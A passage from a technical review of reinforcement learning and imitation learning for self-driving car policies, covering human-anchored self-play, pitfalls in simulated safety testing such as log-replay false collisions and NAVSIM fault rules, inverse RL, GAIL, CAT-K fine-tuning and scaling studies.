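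*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor. Its reference model was trained on a large set of human driving and predicts the movements of everyone in the scene at once. The KL penalty takes the policy as its first argument, as in the earlier derivation, and the policy also gets a reward for actions that the reference model considers likely. Unlike the policy, the reference model receives the whole scene. This could recreate the imitation gap, since the reference model may brake for a pedestrian the policy can't detect.

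Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to simulate traffic realistically. On the Waymo realism test, their policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without human data and 0.716 for their version of human-regularized PPO. The fine-tuned reference model scored 0.766, but it had about 50 times as many parameters and ran about a tenth as fast.

The KL penalty produced most of the improvement. The task reward alone scored 0.70. Adding the KL penalty raised the score to 0.73, while adding only the reward for likely actions lowered it to 0.69. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewarding likely actions reduces variety, because people often have several reasonable options.

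A better anchor made surprisingly little difference. When Chang and colleagues used a small reference model with a realism score of only 0.636, the policy still reached 0.732. Similarly, Cornelisse and colleagues' realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more. This may be because, as in the left-or-right example, the reward already trains the policy to avoid collisions, so the anchor only has to push it toward one of several workable conventions.

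Cornelisse and colleagues point out that SPACeR's main experiment also used human data by having pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded paths during training. The policy could therefore adapt to human movement without help from the anchor. In spiced self-play, by contrast, the policy controls every road user.

Chang and colleagues also compared 38 planners in their simulated traffic. They found that the planners' scores agreed less with log-replay scores than when the reference model controlled the traffic, and took this as a sign that their traffic reacts more realistically. Peng and colleagues, however, had treated closer agreement with log replay as an improvement. Either interpretation needs support from results on real roads.

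*TerraZero* (2026), which describes another self-play system without demonstrations, argues that anchors like the one in human-regularized PPO tie behavior to the recorded drivers and keep self-play from exploring beyond them. The results only partly support this. The anchored policies drove far better than their anchors, but they left the road more often than the policies without an anchor.

### What the thirty minutes leaves out

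The 30 minutes includes only the driving that the anchor copied. Self-play also used up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied road maps, starting positions and goals. Each goal was the last recorded position of a real road user, so the policy learned where people were going and that they could get there within nine seconds. Cornelisse and colleagues say their method uses 2,500 times less human driving data than imitation on the full dataset of 500,000 scenes, but it used only ten times fewer scenes.

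These scenes mattered more than the demonstrations did. The table gives at-fault collision rates in replayed traffic for the same 200 difficult scenes.

| Scenes used for self-play | No human driving data (%) | 30 minutes of human driving data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 100 | 29.9 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

Increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 10,000 reduced at-fault collisions by over 90%, with or without the anchor. Adding the anchor at 10,000 scenes reduced them by a further 41%.

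Maps and starting positions are easier to collect than good demonstrations, so needing fewer demonstrations is still useful. They also don't have to come from human logs, since GIGAFLOW used synthetic maps and random goals. But GIGAFLOW needed a reward with many more terms, and Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test a short reward with a small anchor on synthetic maps.

A small sample of human driving also teaches only the conventions it contains. Two hundred nine-second scenes include plenty of lane keeping and car following, but probably few or no examples of drivers making way for an ambulance or taking turns at a broken traffic light. Policies trained in self-play could develop their own rules for those situations, and the anchor would do little to correct them.

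## Testing whether the combined policy is safer

The self-play policies had different collision rates in replayed and reactive traffic, and the same can happen to any policy that combines imitation with penalties. Someone deciding whether to accept such a policy therefore needs to know how it was tested as well as its collision rate. The most useful comparison is with the imitation policy it would replace, tested in the same scenes and traffic and under the same rules.

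### How the simulated traffic affects the result

Log replay adds collisions that a real driver would have avoided, because replayed road users can't react. It can also remove collisions. If a recorded driver stopped to let the human driver through, the replayed car still stops, even if the policy arrives late or gives no sign that it will go.

Waymax's rule-based drivers brake so reliably that a policy can cut in front of them without causing a collision. Fu and colleagues measured the effect by training policies in each kind of traffic, with a penalty of 1 for each step in a collision or off the road, and testing them in both.

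| Traffic in training | Traffic in the test | Scenes with a collision (%) | Scenes with the car off the road (%) | Distance relative to the human driver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Replayed | 8.67 | 5.16 | 194 |
| Replayed | Rule-based | 4.91 | 4.31 | 215 |
| Rule-based | Replayed | 25.15 | 4.91 | 163 |
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 6.50 | 3.74 | 178 |

Policies trained in replayed traffic had 43% fewer collisions when the test traffic could brake. Some of the collisions that disappeared were probably false alarms, and others were real mistakes that the other cars made up for by braking. Policies trained among rule-based drivers collided almost four times as often in replayed traffic as in the traffic they were trained in. Fu and colleagues think this training gave the policies less incentive to avoid collisions because the other cars would stop. All of these policies drove much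 farther than the human did, so they weren't good drivers, and the effect may be smaller for better ones.

Learned drivers can respond in more varied ways, but they also make mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues tested an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. Its collision rate was 4.4% when other road users replayed their recorded movements and 6.1% when copies of the model controlled every road user. If a model like this controls the traffic in a test, it will cause some of the crashes. It may also respond unrealistically when the tested policy does something that people rarely do.

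A careful tester would therefore use all three kinds of traffic, because an improvement that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from errors in just one. Very small differences are still hard to interpret because the recordings also contain errors. When Fu and colleagues moved the car along its recorded human path, it still collided in about 0.6% of scenes, which they attribute to noise in the recorded positions and vehicle outlines.

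### A car that brakes early

Peng and colleagues describe a typical false alarm in log replay, in which the policy brakes earlier than the human did and the replayed car behind drives into it.

For example, two cars travel at 12 m/s (27 mph), 15 m apart. In the recording, the driver in front starts braking after two seconds, at 3 m/s², and the driver behind does the same one second later. They stop 3 m apart.

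Now the policy drives the front car. It detects the hazard sooner and brakes immediately, just as gently. The replayed car behind still doesn't brake until three seconds have passed. By then, the gap has shrunk to 1.5 m, and the cars collide about 0.2 seconds later at a closing speed of 9 m/s (20 mph). A real driver who reacted within one second, as the recorded driver did, would again have stopped 3 m behind.

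The test can count a collision even when the policy made the safer choice by braking earlier. This may be common, since being hit by another road user was the largest category among the BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues sorted by type. The same misleading collisions can occur during training, where a collision penalty would teach the policy to brake later.

### What at-fault rules correct and what they hide

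At-fault rules deal with this problem by leaving out collisions that the policy's car probably didn't cause. A widely used example is in *NAVSIM* (Dauner and colleagues, 2024), a test bed that gives the policy real sensor data from one moment and asks for a four-second plan. The simulator then moves the car along the plan while all other road users follow their recorded paths. The score for each scene is

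NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each is between 0 and 1. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian sets NC to 0, so the whole scene scores 0. Hitting a static object sets NC to 0.5. Collisions while the car is stationary don't count, nor do some collisions where another car hits it from behind.

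This rule gives the right answer for the car that braked early and gently. But suppose the policy brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason and stops within 9 m. The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s². That driver needs 26.4 m to stop but has only 24 m, and hits the policy's car at about 5 m/s. The rule also leaves out this collision. With a progress score of 0.3, no points for comfort and full marks for the rest, the plan would still score 0.54.

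The rule may also affect which sensors seem useful. Dauner and colleagues found that a planner with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, while a version that also had lidar scored 84.0. They suspect that a view to the rear matters less because the rule discards some rear collisions. Lim and colleagues trained their planner to predict no-fault collisions, and they warn that road users behind the car can get past its safety filter.

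Counting only at-fault collisions instead of all collisions can change which policy looks safer. In Cornelisse and colleagues' test, adding ten minutes of human data to self-play lowered at-fault collisions but raised total collisions. They consider how to test collision avoidance fairly an open question.

A tester can reduce the problem by reporting both counts and then rerunning every excluded collision with a following car that reacts. If that car reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s², the gentle early stop no longer causes a crash, but the sudden stop still does. Collisions that remain should count against the policy, unless the other driver did something no policy could have avoided.

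In NAVSIM, the policy makes only one plan, so the test also can't show whether a combined policy recovers from its own errors, which is a main reason for training in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with closed-loop scores for 151 simple planners. NAVSIM scores agreed with closed-loop scores better than measures of distance from the human path did, and letting the traffic react made little difference to the agreement. This suggests that NAVSIM can rank planners of very different quality, but it is weaker evidence that NAVSIM can rank two similar policies. Dauner and colleagues recommend running closed-loop tests as well.

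### Hard and ordinary scenes

The choice of scenes can change a score as much as the choice of policy. On all the recordings NAVSIM draws from, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79%, and the human driver scored 91%. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes where the simple car did well or the human did badly. On the remaining scenes, the simple car scored 22% and the human 95%. Because the scenes were selected this way, a score on them doesn't estimate how a policy would do in ordinary traffic.

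Hard scenes are still worth testing, because they produce enough failures to compare two policies without a huge number of simulations. But a gain there can hide a loss elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training with penalties cuts the failure rate in the hardest tenth of scenes from 2% to 1%, but raises it in all other scenes from 0.2% to 0.4%. The overall rate then rises from 0.38% to 0.46%, although tests on only the hardest tenth would show failures falling by half.

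Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar conflict when they chose training data by difficulty. They call their curriculum zero-shot because the difficulty classifier learned from other driving software and they did not retrain it for the new policy. The curriculum starts with equal shares of easy and hard recordings and gradually shifts toward the hard ones. By the end of training, the hardest tenth supplies about 35% of the examples and the easiest tenth about 1%.

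Each version of the policy was tested on 20,000 unselected segments. The versions were trained only by imitation, so the table shows the effect of the training scenes, not of collision penalties.

| Training data | Collisions (%) | Left the route (%) | Any failure (%) | Route progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1.46 | 1.38 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
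| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Gradual shift to hard recordings | 1.25 | 1.19 | 2.92 | 80.5 |

The gradual curriculum had the lowest overall failure rate, but its lead over training on the hardest tenth was small compared with the variation between training runs. The policy trained only on the hardest tenth did much better than the curriculum in the hardest test scenes but worse in the easier ones. Testing on only one of these sets could therefore change which policy a tester chooses.

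Recorded scenes can also miss particular dangers. Zhang and colleagues add 24 types of designed highway scenarios, such as a car cutting in or braking ahead. They vary speeds, distances and other settings so that the test includes every pair of values. These scenarios show whether a policy can handle a specific situation, but not how often it would meet that situation on the road.

### When the penalty is also the test score

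BC-SAC is penalized during training for collisions and leaving the road, and its main test measures the same failures. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a safer policy should crash less. But the overlap means that a lower failure rate is partly just confirmation that training reduced what it penalized. If the simulator's collision rule has a loophole, the policy can learn to exploit it, and a test that uses the same rule will score the result as an improvement.

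In the first NAVSIM competition, for example, the winning team extended an existing imitation planner, TransFuser, by training it to predict the benchmark's subscores for many possible plans. The planner then chose a plan using those predictions and a score for resemblance to human driving. The extended planner scored 91.3, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser and 94.8 for the human drivers. The gain may reflect better driving, a closer fit to the scoring rule, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Lim and colleagues train their planner on three of the same quantities, so a high NAVSIM score would also be weak evidence that their planner drives better.

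One way to get stronger evidence is to test the policy in a setting it wasn't trained on. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) takes planners trained only on NAVSIM data and tests them in HUGSIM, a simulator where the surrounding vehicles react. Testers should also keep some measures out of both the reward and the tuning. If engineers try twenty reward weights and keep the one with the best test result, they have optimized the test score even though the policy never trained on it.

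### Measures outside the reward

The following measures cover problems that a collision and off-road penalty can miss or cause.

| Measure | What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance driven, and how many drives end in a standstill | Avoiding crashes by hardly driving |
| Jerk | The typical value and the worst 1% | Harsh braking and steering |
| Rule violations | Red lights, stop signs and wrong-way driving, with or without a crash | Rules that the reward omits |
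| Severity | Change in speed at impact, and who was hit | Fewer but worse crashes |
| Being struck by others | Every such collision, including those the fault rule excludes | Stopping or cutting in where others can't react |
| Physical feasibility | Drives with impossible acceleration or steering | Escapes that a real car couldn't perform |

A measure has to be fine enough to distinguish the policies. All the learned planners that Dauner and colleagues tested scored at least 99.8% for comfort, so a pass-or-fail limit on jerk would be almost useless for finding which of them gives the smoother ride. The original NAVSIM score also left out traffic lights and stop signs. The second version adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

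Feasibility matters because some simulators let a car move in ways that a real one can't. Fu and colleagues trained two cloned policies that chose the car's next position directly. Both collided in about 6% of scenes, but one exceeded the limits for acceleration or steering in 66% of scenes and the other in 0.2%.

The share of crashes above a fixed severity threshold is a better basis for a decision than the single most severe crash, because a larger sample will usually contain a worse extreme. When Cornelisse and colleagues added human data to self-play, the largest change in velocity at impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s, but the first figure is the worst of 213 crashes and the second is the worst of 62.

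### An acceptance decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants to replace an imitation policy with a combined one. Its engineers run both policies in 10,000 ordinary ten-second segments and 2,000 hard ones. They have already removed false alarms by using reactive cars to rerun the excluded collisions. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Imitation, ordinary | Combined, ordinary | Imitation, hard | Combined, hard |
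|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Collisions | 200 | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Collisions per 100 segments | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Distance (km) | 1,000 | 800 | 160 | 152 |
| Collisions per km | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

In ordinary driving, the combined policy had 20% fewer collisions per segment, but it also drove 20% less distance, so its collision rate per kilometer was the same. Given the number of collisions, the true rate per kilometer could be from about 19% lower to 23% higher. In hard scenes, the combined policy still had 37% fewer collisions per kilometer, with a range of about 13% to 54%.

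On this evidence, the company shouldn't accept the policy as a general replacement. The ordinary segments include hard ones in their normal proportion, so if the combined policy does better in the hard segments but no better overall, it probably does worse in some easy ones. The engineers should find those easy segments first.

The engineers should also repeat the test with drives that end at a fixed place, not after a fixed time. In ten seconds, the imitation policy covers an average of 100 m and the combined policy 80 m. If a difficult crossing lies 90 m ahead, the combined policy may not reach it before the test ends. A policy can also lower its collision rate per kilometer by speeding along empty roads. Counting collisions per completed route avoids both problems, provided the engineers also report how many routes each policy failed to finish.

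Adjusting for distance driven can shrink a measured improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that training their RL planner on designed scenarios instead of general traffic reduced collisions in general traffic from 19.8% to 8.9% of scenarios, a drop of 55%. But the distance driven also fell, from 229 m to 172 m, so collisions per kilometer fell by only about 40%. This figure is rough because the distances are medians.

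### From simulation to the road

Fu and colleagues warn that it is hard to guarantee that safety in simulation will carry over to real driving. Each simulator has a different limitation. Waymax doesn't simulate cameras or lidar, so it can't test whether the policy copes with a pedestrian that the sensors miss. NAVSIM uses real sensor data but tests only one decision at a time. Simulators such as HUGSIM combine images with closed-loop driving, but the images are reconstructions.

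Developers' publications show only part of how they use RL in cars on the road. Xiaomi uses self-play RL in the version of *DriveZero* that it deploys on real cars. Lu and colleagues tested BC-SAC only in simulation and don't claim that it drives Waymo's robotaxis. RL could also affect which software reaches the road, even software trained without it, if engineers compare releases in simulated traffic like that of Peng and colleagues.

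No published road data appear to isolate the effect of RL on safety. Crash statistics for a robotaxi fleet reflect the whole system, including its sensors, maps, backup software and choice of streets, so a low crash rate doesn't show what any one training method contributed. A drop in the rate from one year to the next doesn't show this either if the company changed several things at once.

To isolate the effect of adding RL, a developer would have to run the two policies in otherwise identical cars, assign trips to them at random and count crashes per kilometer. If the imitation policy crashed once per 100,000 km (an invented rate) and adding RL halved that rate, each policy would need about 5 million km of driving for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Serious crashes are rarer, so comparing them would take even more driving. Near misses and hard braking could give an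 earlier indication, but the developer would first have to show that they predict crashes for both policies. A policy trained to keep its distance may have fewer near misses without having fewer serious crashes.

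## Whether rewards learned from demonstrations are enough

A simulation test can show that a collision penalty made a policy safer, but not that designers had to write the penalty by hand. Human drivers try to avoid collisions, so a method that infers their goals from recordings might recover the penalty. The policy could then train in closed loop on the inferred reward, and designers would not have to choose weights or look for loopholes in the reward.

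### How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Arora and Doshi, gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. Inverse RL uses recordings of earlier merges to infer a reward that reflects how drivers weigh safety against speed.

In maximum-entropy inverse RL, designers first choose features, f(τ), which are numbers that describe a drive τ, such as its smallest clearance or its harshest braking. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(τ) = w · f(τ). The method assumes that a person chooses each possible drive with probability

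P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′)),

where the sum runs over all the drives the person could have chosen. A drive worth 1 point more is about 2.7 times as likely, so people usually choose well but not always.

Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded drives as likely as possible. The log-probability of a recorded drive τ* is w · f(τ*) − log Σ exp(w · f(τ′)), and its derivative with respect to w is

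f(τ*) − Σ P(τ′) f(τ′).

Averaged over the recordings, this is the expert's feature average minus the policy's. Suppose people leave an average of 1.0 m when passing a parked van and the current policy leaves 0.7 m. The difference is +0.3, so training raises the weight on clearance. It then updates the policy to suit the new reward and compares the averages again, repeating both steps until the averages match.

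The sum over all possible drives is hard to compute because a car can move in endless ways. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimates it from a sample of drives, chosen using knowledge of how vehicles move.

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and its variant MGAIL don't need a list of features. Their discriminator, D(s, a), estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the policy. Training adjusts it to

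maximize E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_policy[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are how often the expert and the policy produce a given state and action. If the expert drives within half a meter of parked cars 2% of the time and the policy does so 4% of the time, D is 1/3 there. Training the policy to raise D makes it drive that close less often. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and scores every action the same. The discriminator is therefore useful as a training signal, but engineers couldn't reuse the final version in another car as a description of good driving.

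### Many rewards explain the same driving

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized inverse RL in 2000, they pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior because it makes every policy optimal. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) quotes Arora and Doshi, who call the search for the best-fitting reward "essentially ill-posed".

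The maximum-entropy assumption rules out the zero reward, which would predict random driving, but many others remain. Suppose that a human policy π is optimal for a reward plus entropy, as in SAC with a temperature of 1. Then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of being in state s. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ].

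Unlimited recordings could determine the driver's policy π, but the value function V can still be any function, and each choice of V gives a different reward that explains the same driving. Recordings from a single environment can't narrow that choice, but later identifiability results show that it can be narrowed with recordings from several environments where the same actions have different effects.

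The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward log π(a | s), the log-probability that a person would take the action. This reward has no term for collisions. If all the recordings come from dry roads, it favors braking as late on a wet road as people did on dry ones, even though the car needs twice the distance to stop. A reward that penalizes collisions could fit the same recordings, but it would favor braking earlier on the wet road.

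The recordings may also contain little information about how bad a collision is compared with other things drivers try to avoid. If every recorded driver could avoid a crash by braking gently, we can't tell from the data whether a crash is as bad as ten hard stops or ten thousand. That ratio matters when a pedestrian steps out from behind the van and only a hard stop can prevent a collision.

None of this is a problem if the car only drives in conditions like those in the recordings, since all the rewards then lead to the same policy. The concern is rare cases, where the recordings also leave the human policy uncertain.

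### What recordings without crashes can establish

Suppose a dataset covers 100,000 miles and contains no crashes. If crashes happen independently and drivers like those recorded average λ crashes per 100,000 miles, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 3.0. At 95% confidence, the true crash rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per 100,000 miles, or one every 33,000 miles.

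The dataset that Lu and colleagues used for BC-SAC was about this size. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper, used 5.6 million miles. If those miles contained no crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate would be one crash every 1.9 million miles. Clearances and braking provide indirect evidence of how careful the drivers were, but estimating a crash rate from them requires further assumptions.

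This calculation limits what anyone can learn from the recordings about human crash rates, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on them has to crash that often. A cloned policy never encounters a crash in training, but in closed loop it crashes in simulation. The lack of crashes in the recordings is then useful because it shows that people don't drive like that.

### Unusual driving and harmful driving

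A discriminator measures how unlike human driving a behavior is, which can differ a lot from how much harm it does. Waiting ten seconds too long behind a van may be far more unusual than passing it 5 cm too close, even if the car scrapes the van.

In theory, a perfect discriminator would still detect every scrape, because if people never touch the van, ρ_E is zero for contact and so is D. A real discriminator has limited capacity and training time, and scrapes are rare. If they make up 0.1% of the policy's states and the discriminator currently gives them a D of 0.5, learning to recognize them perfectly would improve its objective by about 0.0007. If the policy also steers a little more abruptly than people do, so that smooth steering makes up 55% of human driving and 45% of the policy's, learning this difference would improve the objective by 0.010, about 14 times as much. Training therefore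 tends to correct the steering first.

Lu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this kind of insensitivity explains why clipping made up a larger share of MGAIL's sampled failures than of BC-SAC's. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) add that adversarial imitation can be unstable and that the discriminator can overfit. The policy may also settle on one way of driving when people use several.

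Learning rewards from demonstrations also doesn't close the imitation gap. Grislain and colleagues cite earlier work in which GAIL failed in simple environments because the expert could observe more than the learner.

### When collision is one of the features

The case against learned rewards is much weaker if designers include "collision" as a feature in inverse RL. The expert's average for this feature is 0. If the policy collides in 5% of its drives, the expert's average minus the policy's is −0.05, so training lowers the feature's weight in the reward. Training keeps lowering the weight as long as the policy has any collisions, so no one has to choose the size of the penalty.

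The last few collisions take a long time to remove, because each update to the learned collision penalty is proportional to the number that remain. Suppose the policy chooses between two drives that differ only in whether they end in a collision, and each update changes the penalty's weight by the full difference between the average collision rates of the policy and the demonstrations. Getting the collision probability down to 0.1% then takes about 1,000 updates, and getting it down to 0.01% takes about 10,000. A designer who writes the penalty by hand can make it large from the start.

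Errors in the recordings cause a more serious problem. With the false overlaps in Waymax's recordings, the expert's average collision rate would be about 0.006 instead of 0. Once the policy's rate fell below that, the expert's rate minus the policy's would become positive, and training would make the collision weight less severe. A fixed penalty would keep discouraging collisions, but anyone using inverse RL has to remove the false overlaps from the recordings first.

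Small simulated experiments support the idea that suitable features are enough. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) gave the algorithm readings from distance sensors around the car. The learned reward depended on those readings as one would expect, and after a few rounds the car drove without collisions. The demonstrations also matter because they set the weights of the features, which limit what the reward can express. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an early driving simulator in which the car could move to any of three lanes or leave the road on either side, and different demonstrations produced different driving styles.

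Pure imitation may therefore lack the concept of a collision. A designer can supply it as a feature and let the recordings determine how much a collision matters, or supply it as a penalty and decide that directly.

### Inverse RL on the Las Vegas Strip

The most practical test of inverse RL comes from the self-driving company Motional. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) trained a planner called DriveIRL on about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. They say it was the first planner based on inverse RL to drive a car in dense city traffic.

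DriveIRL uses hand-written code to propose 50 to 150 trajectories that follow the route, with accelerations from a hard brake to a moderate speed-up. A safety filter removes the dangerous ones. A small neural network, trained with the maximum-entropy objective, scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The sum in the formula for P(τ) is easy to compute because the list of trajectories is short.

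The filter checks whether the car could follow a trajectory for one second, then brake at 2.5 m/s² and stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s². If both are traveling at 10 m/s (22 mph) and the car holds its speed for the first second, it needs a gap of about 17 m. The filter also limits how abruptly the braking starts, which adds a few meters to that gap.

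The network receives six features that the designers chose, including time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and jerk, instead of the raw scene. The next table gives results from simulations of 1,000 scenes with replayed traffic. Phan-Minh and colleagues average their measures over the length of each scene, so a rate of 0.055 doesn't necessarily mean the car crashed in 5.5% of scenes.

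| Version of DriveIRL | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| No time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| No information on the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| Training examples may include unsafe trajectories | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| No extra weight on examples the network gets wrong | 0.004 | 0.018 |

Removing the time-to-collision feature had by far the largest effect on collisions, which fits the view that a designer must supply this concept to the learned reward. But the feature also carries most of the network's information about vehicles that aren't directly ahead. Without it, the network may have learned that collisions are bad but lacked the data to predict them. Testing a version that kept the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not the time to collision would help distinguish between these explanations.

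The fourth row shows another place where the designers used their own knowledge. The human's exact path is never among the proposed trajectories, so training uses the closest one as the example to learn from. That trajectory is sometimes unsafe even though the human's path was safe, so Phan-Minh and colleagues had to remove unsafe trajectories before choosing the example.

In the final simulated test, on 3,000 scenes, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.003 without the safety filter and 0.001 with it, compared with 0.005 for a standard rule-based planner. DriveIRL also stayed much closer to the human path than the rule-based planner did, which suggests the learned score captured something about human driving that simple rules don't include.

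On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. The safety driver mostly took over in areas where the test rules required it, such as construction zones, but intervened twice for undesired behavior when the filter was off. These drives show that the system works in real traffic, but they are too short to measure safety. Even with no crashes, 15.7 miles could not rule out a rate as high as about one crash every five miles. DriveIRL also had an easier task than most planners, because Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes from the training data and mainly wanted it to learn to follow traffic at a suitable speed.

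### Closed-loop training without any reward

Closed-loop training may not need a reward at all, which is a stronger argument for relying on demonstrations alone than inverse RL is. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues propose CAT-K ("closest among top K"), which fine-tunes a cloned policy on states that the policy reaches in simulation.

At each step, CAT-K takes the policy's K most likely actions and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded car's next position. Suppose K is 3, the recorded driver moved 30 cm to the left, and the policy's three most likely actions move the car 0, 10 and 20 cm left. CAT-K chooses 20 cm, which leaves the car 10 cm from the recorded path. Training then teaches the policy to choose, from all its actions, the one that would best bring the car back to that path.

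The policy needs to stay near the recording because the recorded path is a good target only from nearby. If the policy stopped behind a van that the recorded driver passed, the action that brings the car closest to the recording is to accelerate into the van. When Zhang, Karkus and colleagues sampled from a traffic model's five most likely actions without choosing the one closest to the recording, the model's realism score fell from 0.758 to 0.648. With CAT-K, which chooses the closest of the K most likely actions, and K = 32, the score rose to 0.762.

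They also used CAT-K on a policy that drives one car. The table gives its results in 880 scenes.

| Fine-tuning after cloning | Scenes with a collision (%) | Scenes with the car off the road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68 | 0.53 |
| More cloning | 5.99 | 0.58 |
| Closed loop, always taking the likeliest action | 4.33 | 1.38 |
| CAT-K with K = 3 | 4.22 | 0.35 |

CAT-K reduced collisions by about 26% and off-road driving by about 34% without penalizing either. These percentages are uncertain because they are based on few scenes. Scenes with a collision fell from about 50 to 37, and scenes with the car off the road fell from about 5 to 3. Assuming independent samples, the drop in collisions is only 1.4 standard errors.

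Chang and colleagues provide firmer support. They trained their own versions of a traffic model, and CAT-K fine-tuning cut the model's collision rate from 0.17 to 0.06 and its off-road rate from 0.13 to 0.09. Peng and colleagues' experiments with simulated traffic also support this, because most of the improvement came from closed-loop practice and only a little from the collision penalty.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards are a poor way to make driving realistic, and note that methods using them weren't competitive on Waymo's realism test at the time. This argument is fair for simulated traffic but weaker for safety. Chang and colleagues show a car that continues straight where the recorded car turned into a parking lot. It never leaves the road, yet it gets a low score for following the map. They add that when noise makes a recorded car appear to collide, the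 test scores policies higher if they reproduce the collision.

### More recordings and larger networks

Baniodeh and colleagues argue for scaling up training. They trained 84 networks, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks predicted the movements of up to eight road users at once, and the best ones improved steadily as training compute increased.

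To test the networks as planners, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each one to follow a route. At each step, the planner sampled 128 possible futures for the car, picked one close to the others, and followed it for a tenth of a second. Each test lasted 30 seconds, and the other road users were either replayed from recordings or controlled by learned drivers that could react. The number of failures fell as training compute increased, even though the training included no penalty for collisions.

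A larger network could have achieved this by driving more cautiously. To guard against that, Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the weight each planner gave to progress until all the planners had a similar balance between driving much farther than the human and driving much less far. The BC-SAC comparison had no such adjustment, and BC-SAC's lower failure rate in hard scenes came with less progress in ordinary driving.

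The result also qualifies the finding that accurate imitation doesn't predict good closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared planners with different designs, while in their own experiments they changed only the scale of one design. Within a single design, a lower imitation loss may predict better driving reasonably well.

The study is less informative about collisions. A test counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or drove either much farther or much less far than the human did. Baniodeh and colleagues report only the total number of failures, so collisions could have fallen much more slowly than the other failures.

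The curve that Baniodeh and colleagues fitted also has a constant that more computing doesn't reduce. As an invented example, suppose a network has 1,000 failures, 400 of them are in the constant, and each tenfold increase in computing halves the rest. The total falls to 700, then 550, then 475. A similar constant appears in the imitation loss, where they say it might reflect real unpredictability in traffic, too little data, or information lost between the sensors and the network. A penalty might help with some of these causes but not all. Their largest computing budget was little more than 100 times their smallest, so the value of the constant is uncertain too.

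Making good use of more computing also requires more recordings. In the study's fits, the optimal amount of data grows with computing to the power of 0.44, so ten times the computing calls for about 2.8 times the data. A dataset of 447,000 hours would have to grow to about 1.2 million.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained an imitation model with CAT-K fine-tuning on different amounts of human driving from a smaller dataset and tested it in replayed traffic. The at-fault collision rate was 12.5% with 30 minutes of data, 6.9% with 3 hours, 3.3% with 30 hours and 1.6% with 52 days. On average, each tenfold increase in data cut the rate by about 45%. If that continued, reducing the rate from 1.6% to 0.16% would take about 6,000 times as much data, or roughly 900 years of driving. The extrapolation is crude, and well-chosen recordings could do better, but it shows why simulated collisions, which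 are easy to generate, are attractive for training.

### What explicit penalties add and leave out

In ordinary driving, MGAIL failed less often than BC-SAC when both trained on all the data, which is also evidence for learning from demonstrations alone. A learned reward can therefore work better than a hand-written one when recordings are plentiful.

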